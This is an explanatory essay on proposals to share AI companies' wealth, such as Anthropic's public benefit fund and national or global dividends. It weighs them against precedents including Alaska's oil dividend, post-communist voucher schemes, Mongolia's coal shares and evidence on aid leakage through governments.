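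Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If the 5% were worth $50 billion and were split equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $6.

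Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to public purposes, including through its co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity and a programme that matches employees' donations. That is a large commitment by corporate standards, but the company and the donors choose the causes, so nobody gets a personal claim to the money.

| Proposal | Who would benefit | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
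| Windfall Clause, 2020 | Humanity, by a method left open | Up to 50% of the largest profits | Model contract |
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | Every American adult | 2.5% of company and land value a year | Essay |
| Universal basic compute, 2024 | Everyone | Unspecified | Interview remark |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, 2026 | Every US citizen | Unspecified | Policy proposal |
| Sanders's stock levy, 2026 | Americans | 50%, once | Bill |
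| Altman's government stake, 2026 | The US government | 5% | Proposal |
| Anthropic's fund, 2026 | Recipients that the fund chooses | 5%, perhaps rising | Company commitment, subject to stockholder approval |

### Why are most of the stakes national?

Nearly all the proposals that specify their size and owners are American, even when the arguments for them apply to everyone. Sanders writes that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and that the wealth it generates must therefore benefit humanity. This is much like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the global tree of knowledge. By this argument, a Kenyan novelist whose books helped train the models has as good a claim as a novelist in Vermont, but Sanders's fund would pay only the Vermont novelist.

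The size of each person's share depends heavily on who counts as "everyone." Suppose a fund received stock worth $800 billion, somewhat less than Anthropic's total value earlier in 2026. This one-time stake would be worth about $2,300 per person if divided among 349 million Americans, or about $96 if divided among 8.3 billion people worldwide. If the fund kept the stock and paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $92 a year under the national plan, and each person on Earth would receive about $4 a year under the global one.

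$96 is 80 days' income for a farmer who lives on $1.20 a day in ordinary dollars, while $2,300 is about 15 days' income for someone on $150 a day. But American voters would have an obvious interest in the national plan.

There are better reasons for a national stake than self-interest. Congress can tax American companies and is answerable to American voters, who will have to live with the data centres and the layoffs. It has no authority to run a fund for Kenya, and Kenya might not want it to. Sanders could add that other countries are free to set up their own funds, but Malawi has no company like OpenAI to tax, and half the stock of its AI companies would be worth very little. Malawi could tax foreign AI companies' local sales, but a poor country would raise far less per person than a rich one because its people spend less on AI.

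The effect on jobs is a weaker reason. According to the International Monetary Fund, AI will augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs and up to 60% in advanced economies, which suggests that workers in rich countries could face more disruption. But their governments also have more money to help them. And a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI system gets nothing from an American fund.

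Companies don't have this excuse for leaving out people abroad, because no general rule prevents a private fund from paying them. In May 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to lead to more support for "ensuring that everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity" that AI creates. Whether the Public Benefit Fund will try to do that depends on rules the company said it would publish later.

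### Proposals for a global dividend

A few proposals would pay people everywhere. Besides MacAskill's population-based tranche, the main ones come from nonprofits. Yelizarova's proposal for the Windfall Trust, a global dividend that would start with the poorest communities, is the most complete account of how such a payment might begin. But the Trust can't tax anyone, so the dividend would depend on companies or governments choosing to fund it.

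The Windfall Clause could provide part of the missing money. Companies would sign a binding promise to pay before they knew whether they would become enormously profitable, and a body like the Windfall Trust would receive the payments. But a company that expected such profits would have the most to lose by signing, and the scheme would raise very little unless at least one signatory became far more profitable than any company is today.

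Equal Right, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide basic income, proposes a Global AI Commons Fund. The group is better known for a climate plan that would charge fossil fuel companies for what they extract and divide the money equally among everyone on Earth. Oil suits this approach because a government can count the barrels that leave a well. AI companies don't use up the books and websites that their models learn from, so a fund would have to base its charges on something else, such as the companies' revenue or chips.

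Chips are probably the easiest to count, because a small number of firms design and make the most advanced ones. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on AI chips, a 10% levy would raise $100 billion, or $12 per person. But chipmakers would pass on some of the cost, making AI more expensive for people in poor countries too. The United States and the few other countries that supply the chips would also have to agree to collect the money and send most of it abroad.

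A global dividend has to be very large before each person gets much. Paying everyone on Earth $1 a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, which would require a fund of about $76 trillion paying out 4% of its value annually. At the same rate, Anthropic's 5% stake, at $50 billion, would pay each person about 24 cents a year. That $2 billion a year could instead pay $48 to everyone in Malawi, a country of about 22 million people, with nearly half left over.

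## What happened where people were given equal shares or dividends?

Most proposals for sharing AI's profits have not been tried, but several governments have given equal payments or equal shares to everyone under their authority, from oil, coal, casinos and the factories of former communist states. None of these schemes crossed borders, but they are the best evidence of what happens to an equal share once people have it. Alaska's is the best known, and both Sanders and Yelizarova cite it.

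### Alaska's oil money

In 1967, oil companies discovered a vast field on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. The state's total budget was $124 million in 1969, and in 1981 it received $3.7 billion from petroleum, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save some of the money for later generations and keep the state from wasting the rest.

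In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into it, and the state may use this principal only for investments that produce income. The amendment sent the earnings to the general budget unless a law provided otherwise, and it did not guarantee anyone a dividend.

Alaska's legislature added a dividend in 1980, but the original version was unequal. It would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a one-year resident would have received $50 and someone who had lived there since 1959 would have received $1,050. The Zobels, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

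Alaska defended the plan partly as a reward for long-term residents' past contributions. The U.S. Supreme Court said this wasn't a legitimate purpose, because a state could use the same reasoning to set taxes or university fees by length of residence. It also quoted a state legislator who had noted that newcomers helped build the pipeline that made the dividend possible.

Another of the state's arguments is more relevant to a global fund. Residents who expect to share the income equally with a much larger population in twenty years have a reason to press for quick, risky returns now. The Court didn't deny this, but held that it couldn't justify paying people more for years they had lived in Alaska before the law existed. The ruling concerns what an American state owes its own citizens, so it wouldn't bind an AI venture, but it explains why Alaska's dividend is equal.

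The state paid its first dividends, $1,000 to each eligible resident, later in 1982. Since then the law has set out a formula, which the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* describes in three steps:

income available = 21% × the fund's net income over the last five years

money for dividends = 50% × income available

dividend = money for dividends ÷ number of eligible people

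Suppose the fund earns $5 billion a year for five years. The income available is 21% of $25 billion, or $5.25 billion, and half of that is about $2.6 billion. Divided among 685,000 people, that is about $3,800 each. The formula gives residents slightly more than half of an average year's earnings.

### The cut of 2016

For more than thirty years, Alaska's legislature voted every year for the transfer that funded the dividends. Then oil prices collapsed and the state ran large deficits. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each eligible resident received $1,022.

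Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's earnings to dividends automatically, without the possibility of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids earmarking state revenue, and the court read the amendment as an exception only for money going into the fund. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, which the governor can veto.

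Alaska's dividend formula was still law in January 2025, according to the statute on FindLaw. Bohrer (2025) reported in *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* that politicians now set the amount instead, and that since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to balance the budget. She put the 2025 dividend under the old formula at about $3,800, but Alaskans got $1,000.

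| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | None |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None |
| 2022 | $3,284 | About $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the Juneau Empire, and the 2024 figures from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2024 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount and Energy Relief* (2024). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the latest amount. Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026) attributes the extra $200 to oil prices that the Iran war had pushed up. American consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so $1,000 now buys less than a third of what it did then.

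The Alaska Permanent Fund returned 12.42% in the year to June 2026 and ended it with $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents. Residents cannot sell, borrow against or bequeath any of it, and they lose the dividend if they move to another state.

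That year the state drew $3.8 billion from the fund. The 2025 dividends cost about $685 million, or 18% of the draw, while dividends under the old formula would have cost about $2.6 billion. The money the state kept paid for schools and other services, but every resident gave up the same $2,800, regardless of income. For a family of four, that was $11,200. A state income tax, which Alaska doesn't have, would have taken more from people with higher incomes.

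Supporters had hoped that the dividend would give Alaskans a reason to guard the fund, and to some extent it has. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on government, and the principal is still intact. The dividend itself has been protected much less well, even though more than 600,000 people receive it and most of them can vote. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. His last budget proposal, for 2026, would have paid about $3,600 per person, but KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) called it a long shot because it would have used about half of the state's savings. Recipients do seem to have some influence, since the Juneau Empire found that dividends since 2020 have been larger in election years than in other years.

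This weakens the argument that voters will protect a payment that goes to everybody. Alaskans' dividend competes with their own schools for state money, and a voter with children might sensibly prefer the schools. The dispute continues. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the November 2026 election for governor, wants to amend the constitution's Permanent Fund clause, according to Keithley's (2026) *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, wants the amendment to also guarantee that it is paid.

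### Did the dividend change work or poverty?

A common worry about unconditional payments is that people will stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Every Alaskan became eligible for the dividend at about the same time, so Jones and Marinescu couldn't compare recipients with other residents. Instead, they used national survey data up to 2014 to compare Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before 1982.

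Jones and Marinescu found no effect of Alaska's dividend on the share of people in work. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, so some people probably cut their hours. The researchers think the dividend's effect on local spending offset any fall in people's willingness to work. Consistent with this, employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in industries that sell to the rest of the country.

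The estimate could have missed a modest effect in either direction, because the treatment group is a single state with only a few years of data before the first payment. The dividend was also one or two thousand dollars a year for most of the period, which is too little to live on. The result is therefore reassuring about a $48 AI dividend in Zurich but provides little evidence about one large enough to replace a salary.

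The spending effect should carry over to poor countries. A Malawian village that received dividends from an AI venture would get money from outside, as Alaska does, and some of it would go to local shops. But the world as a whole can't get money from outside, so any spending the dividend added in Malawi would come from shareholders or buyers of AI elsewhere.

In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), the economist Matthew Berman and Random Reamey used census surveys to calculate household incomes with and without the dividend. They estimated that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, about 2% to 3% of the population, above the federal poverty line each year. Their method assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which Jones and Marinescu's findings make fairly plausible.

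Berman's *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018) found that the dividend had substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous families, but that the effect was shrinking. A payment that doesn't keep up with prices will do less for the poor each year. Other economists have studied whether the dividend raised Alaska's birth rate, a question that matters most when shares are allocated by population.

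### Russia's vouchers

Unlike Alaska, Russia gave its people something like shares. In October 1992 the government began offering every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. Nearly everyone collected one, and the government gave out roughly 144 million within a few months. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said each voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

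Russians could use a voucher to bid for shares in state companies, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it. Street dealers were buying vouchers almost as soon as the government issued them. Consumer prices rose about twenty-six-fold in 1992, which wiped out many families' savings, and pensioners who needed food had little use for shares in a factory. For most of the scheme, a voucher sold for between $5 and $20. Surveys suggested that about a quarter of Russians sold theirs, while roughly a third of all vouchers went to funds, many of which later collapsed or disappeared.

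Those prices valued the companies at very little. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who worked on the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the voucher auctions implied a value of under $12 billion for all of Russian industry, including oil and gas.

Russia's privatised companies mostly went to the people who already worked in them. The law let managers and workers buy a majority of their own firm at a low price before outsiders could bid, and about three quarters of firms chose this option. Everyone received the same voucher, but an oil worker could also buy shares cheaply in an oil company, while a teacher could not buy shares in her school. *Kremlin Capitalism* (Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse, 1997) found that managers and workers together held about 65% of the average privatised firm in 1994 and 58% in 1996. Over time, managers gained at the expense of ordinary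 workers.

Cheap voucher sales only partly explain the rise of the Russian oligarchs, which Yelizarova blames on them. The sales help to explain why most Russians ended up with very little, and some businessmen did buy vouchers in bulk. But several of the biggest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" deals of 1995 and 1996, when banks lent the government money against its stakes in oil and metal companies and kept the stakes when it didn't repay. Vladimir Potanin's bank obtained 38% of Norilsk Nickel, the world's largest nickel producer, for a loan of about $170 million. These deals didn't involve vouchers, so a ban on selling vouchers would have protected households from bad bargains but wouldn't have stopped the government from selling the best companies cheaply to its allies.

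### Czechoslovakia's points

Czechoslovakia held the first bidding in its scheme in May 1992, before Russia had issued any vouchers, although Yelizarova presents it as a later and better version of the Russian scheme. Any adult citizen could buy a booklet of 1,000 investment points for 1,035 crowns, about a week's average wages, and use the points to bid for shares in nearly 1,500 companies. If bidders wanted far more shares in a company than were available, the government raised the price and everyone bid again in the next round.

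Few people were interested until Viktor Kožený, a young Harvard graduate, began advertising his "Harvard" investment funds, which had no connection to the university. He promised to pay people ten times what their booklets had cost. About 8.5 million people, most of the adult population, eventually took part.

People could not legally sell their points, but they could assign them to a fund, and they assigned about 72% of them. Banks in which the state still held large stakes had set up many of the biggest funds. Millions of citizens therefore formally owned Czech industry, but a small number of fund managers controlled it. Once the shares began trading in 1993, many citizens sold theirs. Some managers moved the companies' assets into their own businesses, often legally, a practice economists have since called "tunnelling", after the Czech word for it. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech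 court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010.

Ordinary Czechs still did better than ordinary Russians. The first wave included companies with a book value of about 300 billion crowns, or 35,000 for each booklet, so people who sold at a large discount could still make a good profit on the 1,035 crowns they had paid. Yelizarova credits public education campaigns and a more stable economy. The economy seems the better explanation, because much of what people knew about the scheme came from the funds' advertising rather than from public education campaigns. Prices in Czechoslovakia rose by about 11% in 1992, so people could wait to sell.

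### Mongolia's coal shares

Mongolia is the closest precedent for giving every person equity in one very valuable venture. In 2011, at the height of a mining boom, the government decided to give every citizen shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that mines part of one of the world's largest coal deposits, in the Gobi desert. It first allotted each citizen 536 shares, which together made up about 10% of the company, and later doubled the number to 1,072.

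The government valued each share at 933 tögrög, which made a full holding worth one million tögrög, or about $800 at the time, and the whole company worth about $11 billion. The government assumed that the company would soon list on foreign stock exchanges. The company postponed the listing repeatedly as coal prices fell and politicians argued over foreign ownership, so no market has ever tested the government's price.

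Because the company was not listed, citizens had nowhere to sell their shares, except mainly to the state. Around the 2012 election, some people, including pensioners, gave up shares for cash, and others exchanged some of theirs for tuition fees or health insurance. The company had also taken a large advance from Chalco, a Chinese aluminium company, which it had to repay in coal, so for years it paid shareholders nothing. Around 2020 it paid roughly 96,000 tögrög on a full holding, about $34. In early 2024, after a very good year, it paid about 350,000, or $100. That was about a third of the government's original valuation of a million tögrög, but only an eighth of the valuation's original dollar value, because a million tögrög was by then worth only about $290.

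Mongolia's scheme kept ownership equal. More than a decade later, most adults still held a full block of shares, and no oligarch had bought up everyone else's. The trade-off was that people could not use their shares to raise money in an emergency. The state also kept about 80% of the company and chose its managers. Shareholders depended on profits being reported honestly, and in December 2022 protesters filled the capital's main square over allegations that officials had stolen coal.

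The government also gave out the shares only once. Children born afterwards own none, and they are now perhaps a quarter of the population. A family can have an older child who receives a dividend and a younger one who doesn't.

### Iran's shrinking transfer and the Cherokee trusts

In December 2010, Iran cut its subsidies for fuel and bread and began the largest cash scheme of this kind, paying 455,000 rials (about $45) a month per person to more than 90% of the population. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018) that the payments equaled 29% of the median household's income and that people generally didn't work less, except perhaps some in their twenties.

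The government set the payment in rials and didn't raise it when prices rose. Sanctions and heavy government borrowing led to years of high inflation, and by the end of 2014 the transfer bought less than half of what it had at the start. By the end of 2018 it bought about a quarter. Parliament never had to vote for this cut of about 75%, which may be why it happened so easily.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, gives half of its casino profits to the tribal government and half to its members in equal payments twice a year. According to Yelizarova, each payment has grown to between $3,000 and $6,000, tribal law protects the payments, and young people often have to take a money management course before they can collect. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until they reach adulthood, whereas Alaska pays a child's dividend to a parent. Federal law requires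 tribes that make such payments to protect the interests of minors.

Adults' payments still helped children. Randall Akee and colleagues, in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), compared Cherokee children with their non-Cherokee neighbours, and children who were younger when the payments began with those who were older. Among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year for the household gave a child about one more year of education by age 21.

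Tribal members must have an ancestor on a 1924 tribal roll and at least one-sixteenth Eastern Cherokee ancestry. People who don't meet these requirements get no payment, even if they have worked at the casino since it opened.

### What carries over to a fund with no state behind it?

A global AI fund would have no constitution, tax collectors or police. It would also have no schools or roads to pay for, so its payments would not compete with public services for money. That competition did the most damage in Alaska. The fund's managers could still want to spend more on themselves or on favourite projects, so the founders could write the payout formula into a trust deed or treaty that the managers have no power to change. Alaska's experience suggests that they should protect the payment as firmly as the principal, because the legislature respected the principal, which the constitution protected,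 but overrode the payout formula, which was only in a statute.

The rest of Alaska's protection is harder to copy. The constitution requires the state to keep putting royalties into the fund, and courts can enforce that. A global fund that relied on yearly contributions could do little if the United States stopped paying, as Congress has often done with its UN dues. The fund would be safer if the founders irrevocably transferred the venture's shares to it at the start. Even then, the country that hosted it could tax it, freeze its assets or change the law on trusts. Members might reduce that risk by spreading the assets over several countries.

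A fund also needs cash to pay dividends. Alaska's fund invested its oil money broadly, while an AI fund would probably hold most of its wealth in one venture. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects to Sanders's proposal, arguing that technology companies barely pay dividends because they reinvest their profits, so a public fund would have to sell shares to pay people. If a fund sold 4% of its remaining shares every year, it would have half as many after 17 years, and half as many votes if the shares carried votes. The founders could instead require the venture to pay out part of its profits, but this would leave it with less money for its next training run.

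Whether people may sell their shares matters even more for a global fund than it did in Russia. An equal share worth $1,200 would be almost three years' income for the Malawian farmer. A broker who offered her $300 would be offering eight months' income, but only a quarter of the share's value. No global regulator could police all the brokers, but the fund could ignore any transfer and pay only the original owner. The farmer might still promise her dividends to a moneylender, as people do with wages and pensions. Letting her sell a small part of her share back to the fund at a fair price would give her some help in an emergency without creating a market for the rest.

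Indexation is easier, because a share of a venture's value rises with the venture. Iran's mistake was to promise a fixed number of rials. A fund could instead promise a percentage of its average value over several years, so that payments don't change suddenly. Alaska has used a rule like this since 2018 for its total draw, which is about 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Suppose the AI fund is worth $10 trillion and pays 4% of its average value over the last five years, or $48 per person, and then its value halves. A payment based on the latest value would fall to $24 at once. With averaging, it would fall to about $43 at first and reach $24 only after five years at the lower value. During those years the fund would be paying out more than 4% of its current value, so the averaging period can't be very long.

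Averaging doesn't protect recipients from inflation if the fund itself doesn't keep pace. Alaska is supposed to move some of its fund's earnings into the principal each year to offset inflation. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation estimated that this required about $1.5 billion in the last fiscal year, but the legislature appropriated nothing for it. A global fund would also have to choose a currency. Dollar payments would protect a farmer in a country with high inflation much better than payments her own government converted at an official rate.

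Eligibility would be simpler than in Alaska, because a fund for everyone on Earth needs no residence test and would have no obvious reason to exclude prisoners. Alaskans must apply every year and show that they lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Some prisoners and people with felony convictions can't collect, as El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) explains. A global fund would still have to verify that each recipient exists and collects only once. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. At $48 each, the fund would owe about $38 billion a year to people it couldn't identify, most of them among the poorest. Without a state to register them, it would need help from mobile phone companies, aid agencies and the governments it was meant to bypass.

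The fund would also have to decide whether to hold children's shares in trust or pay them to their parents. If it invested a child's $48 each year at 4% above inflation, she would have about $1,230 at 18, enough to start a small business in Malawi. The Cherokee trusts do something similar with much larger sums, but Cherokee parents were also receiving thousands of dollars of their own. A Malawian mother with four children would get $48 a year if their shares went into trusts and $240 if the fund paid her for all of them. If the children are hungry now, a trust is a poor way to treat them as equal owners.

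## Can governments be trusted to hold their people's shares?

A venture can pay governments more easily than it can find and pay eight billion people, but governments may not pass the money on to everyone. Suppose two countries have ten million people each and the venture pays $48 per person a year, so each government receives $480 million. The first government sends $48 to every resident. The second gives $480 to each of the ruling party's million members and nothing to anyone else. Both countries pay out an average of $48 per person, but in the second, nine people out of ten get nothing.

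This is the trustee objection to government-held shares. What a person actually receives is:

her payment = $48 × fraction of the money that reaches residents × her portion relative to an equal split

A per-capita key guarantees only the $48. The government controls the other two terms, and either of them can be zero.

How serious it is for a government to keep the money depends on who owns the share. If it belongs to a farmer in Malawi, a venture hasn't paid her when it pays a government it knows will keep the money, just as a bank doesn't repay a customer by handing her savings to a thief. If it belongs to Malawians as a people, paying their government could be enough, provided the government acts for them. But the argument from moral equality is about individuals, so people who rely on it can't easily adopt the view that the share belongs to a people.

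### Uganda's school grants

In the early 1990s, Uganda's central government gave primary schools a per-pupil grant for textbooks, chalk and other supplies. It was 2,500 shillings for each child in the first four grades and 4,000 for each older child, and the money went through district offices. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) surveyed 250 government primary schools and compared the grants intended for them between 1991 and 1995 with what the schools' own records showed they had received.

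Schools received 13% of their grant on average. In a typical year, 73% got less than 5% and only 10% got more than half. The treasury had released nearly all the money and the districts had banked it, so it disappeared between the district office and the school. Reinikka and Svensson heard that much of it went on patronage and local politics, including higher allowances for councillors. If an AI dividend leaked at the same rate, about $6 of the farmer's $48 would reach her.

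The grants that did arrive were also unequal, although on paper every child was due the same amount. Most of the money went to officials, and most of the rest went to children who were less poor, because schools in better-off communities were better at pressing officials for their grants. Schools in poor communities got little or nothing. The World Bank's 1996 calculation did not reflect this because it used budget figures, which showed the poorest fifth of Ugandan households benefiting about as much from spending on primary schools as the richest fifth.

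Few parents had heard of the grant, which made it easy to take. Teachers knew what they should be paid, and officials were more careful with salaries, although a payroll clean-up found that 20% of salaries in 1993 had gone to teachers who didn't exist. Equal dividends are easier to check, because if everyone is owed $48, a radio announcement of the amount is enough for people to know whether they have been cheated.

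By 2001, about 80% of the grant was reaching Ugandan schools. Development economists often credit the government's decision to publish the amounts in newspapers, but Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argues that this was only part of the reason. Schools with access to newspapers did receive a larger share than others. But the government had also stopped paying districts a single lump sum for many purposes, and the World Bank and the American aid agency USAID had made their support conditional on better accounting. The total grant was also about four times as large by then, and Hubbard estimates that the amount going missing fell by only 12% after inflation.

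Uganda's donors could insist on audits because they could stop paying. A venture would find it harder to stop paying a government that legally owned shares in it. Ownership therefore protects recipients from a donor who changes his mind, but it also makes a corrupt government harder to hold to account.

### Aid and offshore accounts

Uganda in the early 1990s was recovering from years of war, so it may have been unusually bad at keeping track of money. Reinikka and Svensson report that similar surveys in other African countries found similar problems. Other economists have looked for diverted money in foreign banks.

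*Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) compares the dates of World Bank payments to the 22 countries that depended most on its aid with confidential quarterly figures on their deposits in foreign banks between 1990 and 2010. When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by 3.4% in the same quarter. Their deposits in countries such as Germany and France didn't rise.

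Haven deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the leakage rate was:

3.4% × 2.2% of GDP = 0.075% of GDP

0.075% ÷ 1% = 7.5% of the aid

The data didn't show whose accounts these were. A war or financial crisis might have brought in aid and driven out private money at the same time, but the result held without those episodes, and deposits hadn't been rising unusually fast before the aid arrived. Local contractors might have been moving their earnings abroad, but the flows were smaller when local contractors did more of the work. Theft or kickbacks among the elite seem the most likely explanation.

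The leakage was about 15% in the seven most aid-dependent countries and about 4% in a broader group of 46, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Both rates omit money that officials spent at home or held through shell companies abroad.

A dividend of $48 per person would be about a tenth of Malawi's GDP. The 15% rate may be the better guide, since it comes from the seven most aid-dependent countries, where World Bank aid exceeded 3% of GDP, though seven countries is a small sample. At that rate, about $7 of each $48 would go offshore. The other $41 might still not reach the farmer, because the rate counts only money that arrived in havens.

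AI dividends would also resemble oil money more than aid, because no donor would supervise how governments spent them. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier research that put the leakage from oil income at 15% in countries with weak political institutions. They think monitoring by donors is a plausible reason the rate for aid was lower.

### Does oil money make governments worse?

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about the "resource curse", the theory that income from oil and minerals harms the countries that receive it. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported in 1995 that countries whose economies relied heavily on exporting natural resources had grown more slowly than others over the previous two decades. Many later studies found that oil helps autocrats stay in power, encourages corruption, and makes civil war more likely in poorer countries. The usual explanation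 is that a ruler with oil money doesn't need to tax people, so he has less reason to listen to them, and he can pay supporters and soldiers.

Critics reply that many of these studies have cause and effect the wrong way round. If a war destroys a country's factories, oil will make up a larger part of what remains, even if the oil did no harm. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, summarises the main research on this side. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that countries with more resources in the ground had grown faster and had better institutions, and argued that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that even dependence on resources didn't undermine democracy.

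In 2014, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo had missed a change in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. They found that after about 1980, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. If they are right, the harm comes from governments' control of the money and not from the oil itself, which is a reason to prefer individual accounts to government-held shares.

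The evidence on economic growth is less clear. *The Evolution of the Natural Resource Curse Thesis* (Badeeb, Lean and Clark, 2016) reviewed the research and found conflicting results and no consensus on the net effect. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) concluded that resources can be a curse or a blessing, and gave Botswana and Norway as successes. So there is no good reason to expect an AI dividend to ruin every government that receives one. The risk is greatest where rulers are already unaccountable, and equal per-person shares would give those rulers as much per head as Norway gets.

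### Paying people directly

Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian argued in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003) that Nigeria should give its oil money to its citizens. Nigeria had earned about $350 billion from oil over 35 years, after paying the foreign oil companies. Meanwhile the proportion of Nigerians living on less than $1 a day had risen from about 36% in 1970 to almost 70% in 2000. Much of the money had gone to projects such as the Ajaokuta steelworks, which had cost billions of dollars and had not produced any steel for sale. The two economists admitted that paying every citizen would be difficult, but thought it would be far better than continuing as before.

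Paul Segal estimated in *Resource Rents, Redistribution, and Halving Global Poverty* (2011) that if every developing country shared its resource income equally among its own citizens, the number of people living on less than $1 a day would fall by 27% to 66%, depending on his assumptions. Segal's dividend would be equal only within each country, so people in Malawi, which has little oil or gas, would get much less than people in Angola. A dividend from a global venture would avoid this problem.

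Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, called his version "oil to cash". In it, governments would pay the money to citizens and then tax part of it back. If Malawians received $48 each and the government taxed it at 25%, it would collect $12 per person, or about $264 million a year, and every taxpayer would know how much it had taken. Moss expected people to keep a closer watch on money they had held themselves.

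Very few governments pay oil money directly to their citizens. The politicians who would have to pass the law usually control that money, and Iran introduced its payments mainly to make up for higher fuel and bread prices. Nigeria's government already controls the country's oil, but it wouldn't control an AI venture's profits until the venture sent them. The venture's founders could therefore pay individuals from the beginning without asking politicians to give anything up.

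Americans who propose sharing AI's wealth often don't explain how it would reach citizens. In an op-ed for The Information, Scott Stanford complains that every recent proposal leaves the equity with the government and that none explains how a citizen would ever see a dollar. That is unfair to Bernie Sanders, whose fund would make direct payments, but a reasonable criticism of Sam Altman's idea of giving the US government 5%.

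### People without bank accounts or papers

Direct payment works only if the fund can reach people. In the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025* survey, 79% of the world's adults had an account with a bank or a mobile-money service, which lets people store and send money by phone. About 1.3 billion adults had no account, but around 900 million of them owned a mobile phone. The remaining 400 million or so, who had neither an account nor a mobile phone, would be owed about $19 billion a year at $48 each.

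Governments can set up mobile payments quickly. When Togo locked down in April 2020, its government set up a payment scheme called Novissi in about ten days. People applied by typing a short code into a basic phone, and the government checked their details against the electoral roll and sent the money to their phones. But anyone who wasn't on the roll got nothing, and a global fund would need its own equivalent of the roll.

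Fees could also take a larger share of small payments. If withdrawing cash costs 25 cents, someone who collects $4 every month loses about 6% of it, while someone who collects $48 once a year loses about 0.5%. A poor household might still prefer monthly payments because it needs money for food throughout the year.

Checking identity is a harder problem than making payments, because someone who can register ten times can collect ten shares. India's Aadhaar system, the largest attempt to solve this problem, has given identity numbers to more than a billion people after checking their fingerprints and irises against those already registered. People without documents can enrol if an approved person vouches for them.

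The evidence on using biometric identification to deliver benefits is mixed. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a programme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh that paid pensions and public-works wages with biometric cards. The government introduced the cards in a random order across an area of about 19 million people, and leakage from the public-works programme fell by about 40%. The same economists later studied a rule in Jharkhand, another Indian state, that required people to pass a biometric check to collect subsidised food. The check by itself didn't reduce leakage, and people who hadn't already registered their identity number lost about 10% of their benefits.

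A private system might bypass governments. World ID, from a company that Altman co-founded, uses a device called an Orb to photograph people's irises and turn each image into a code. The system compares the code with existing ones to confirm that the person hasn't registered before. This "proof of personhood" aims to show that someone is a unique human being without revealing their name. In late 2025, the project said it had verified about 17 million people, or 0.2% of the world's population.

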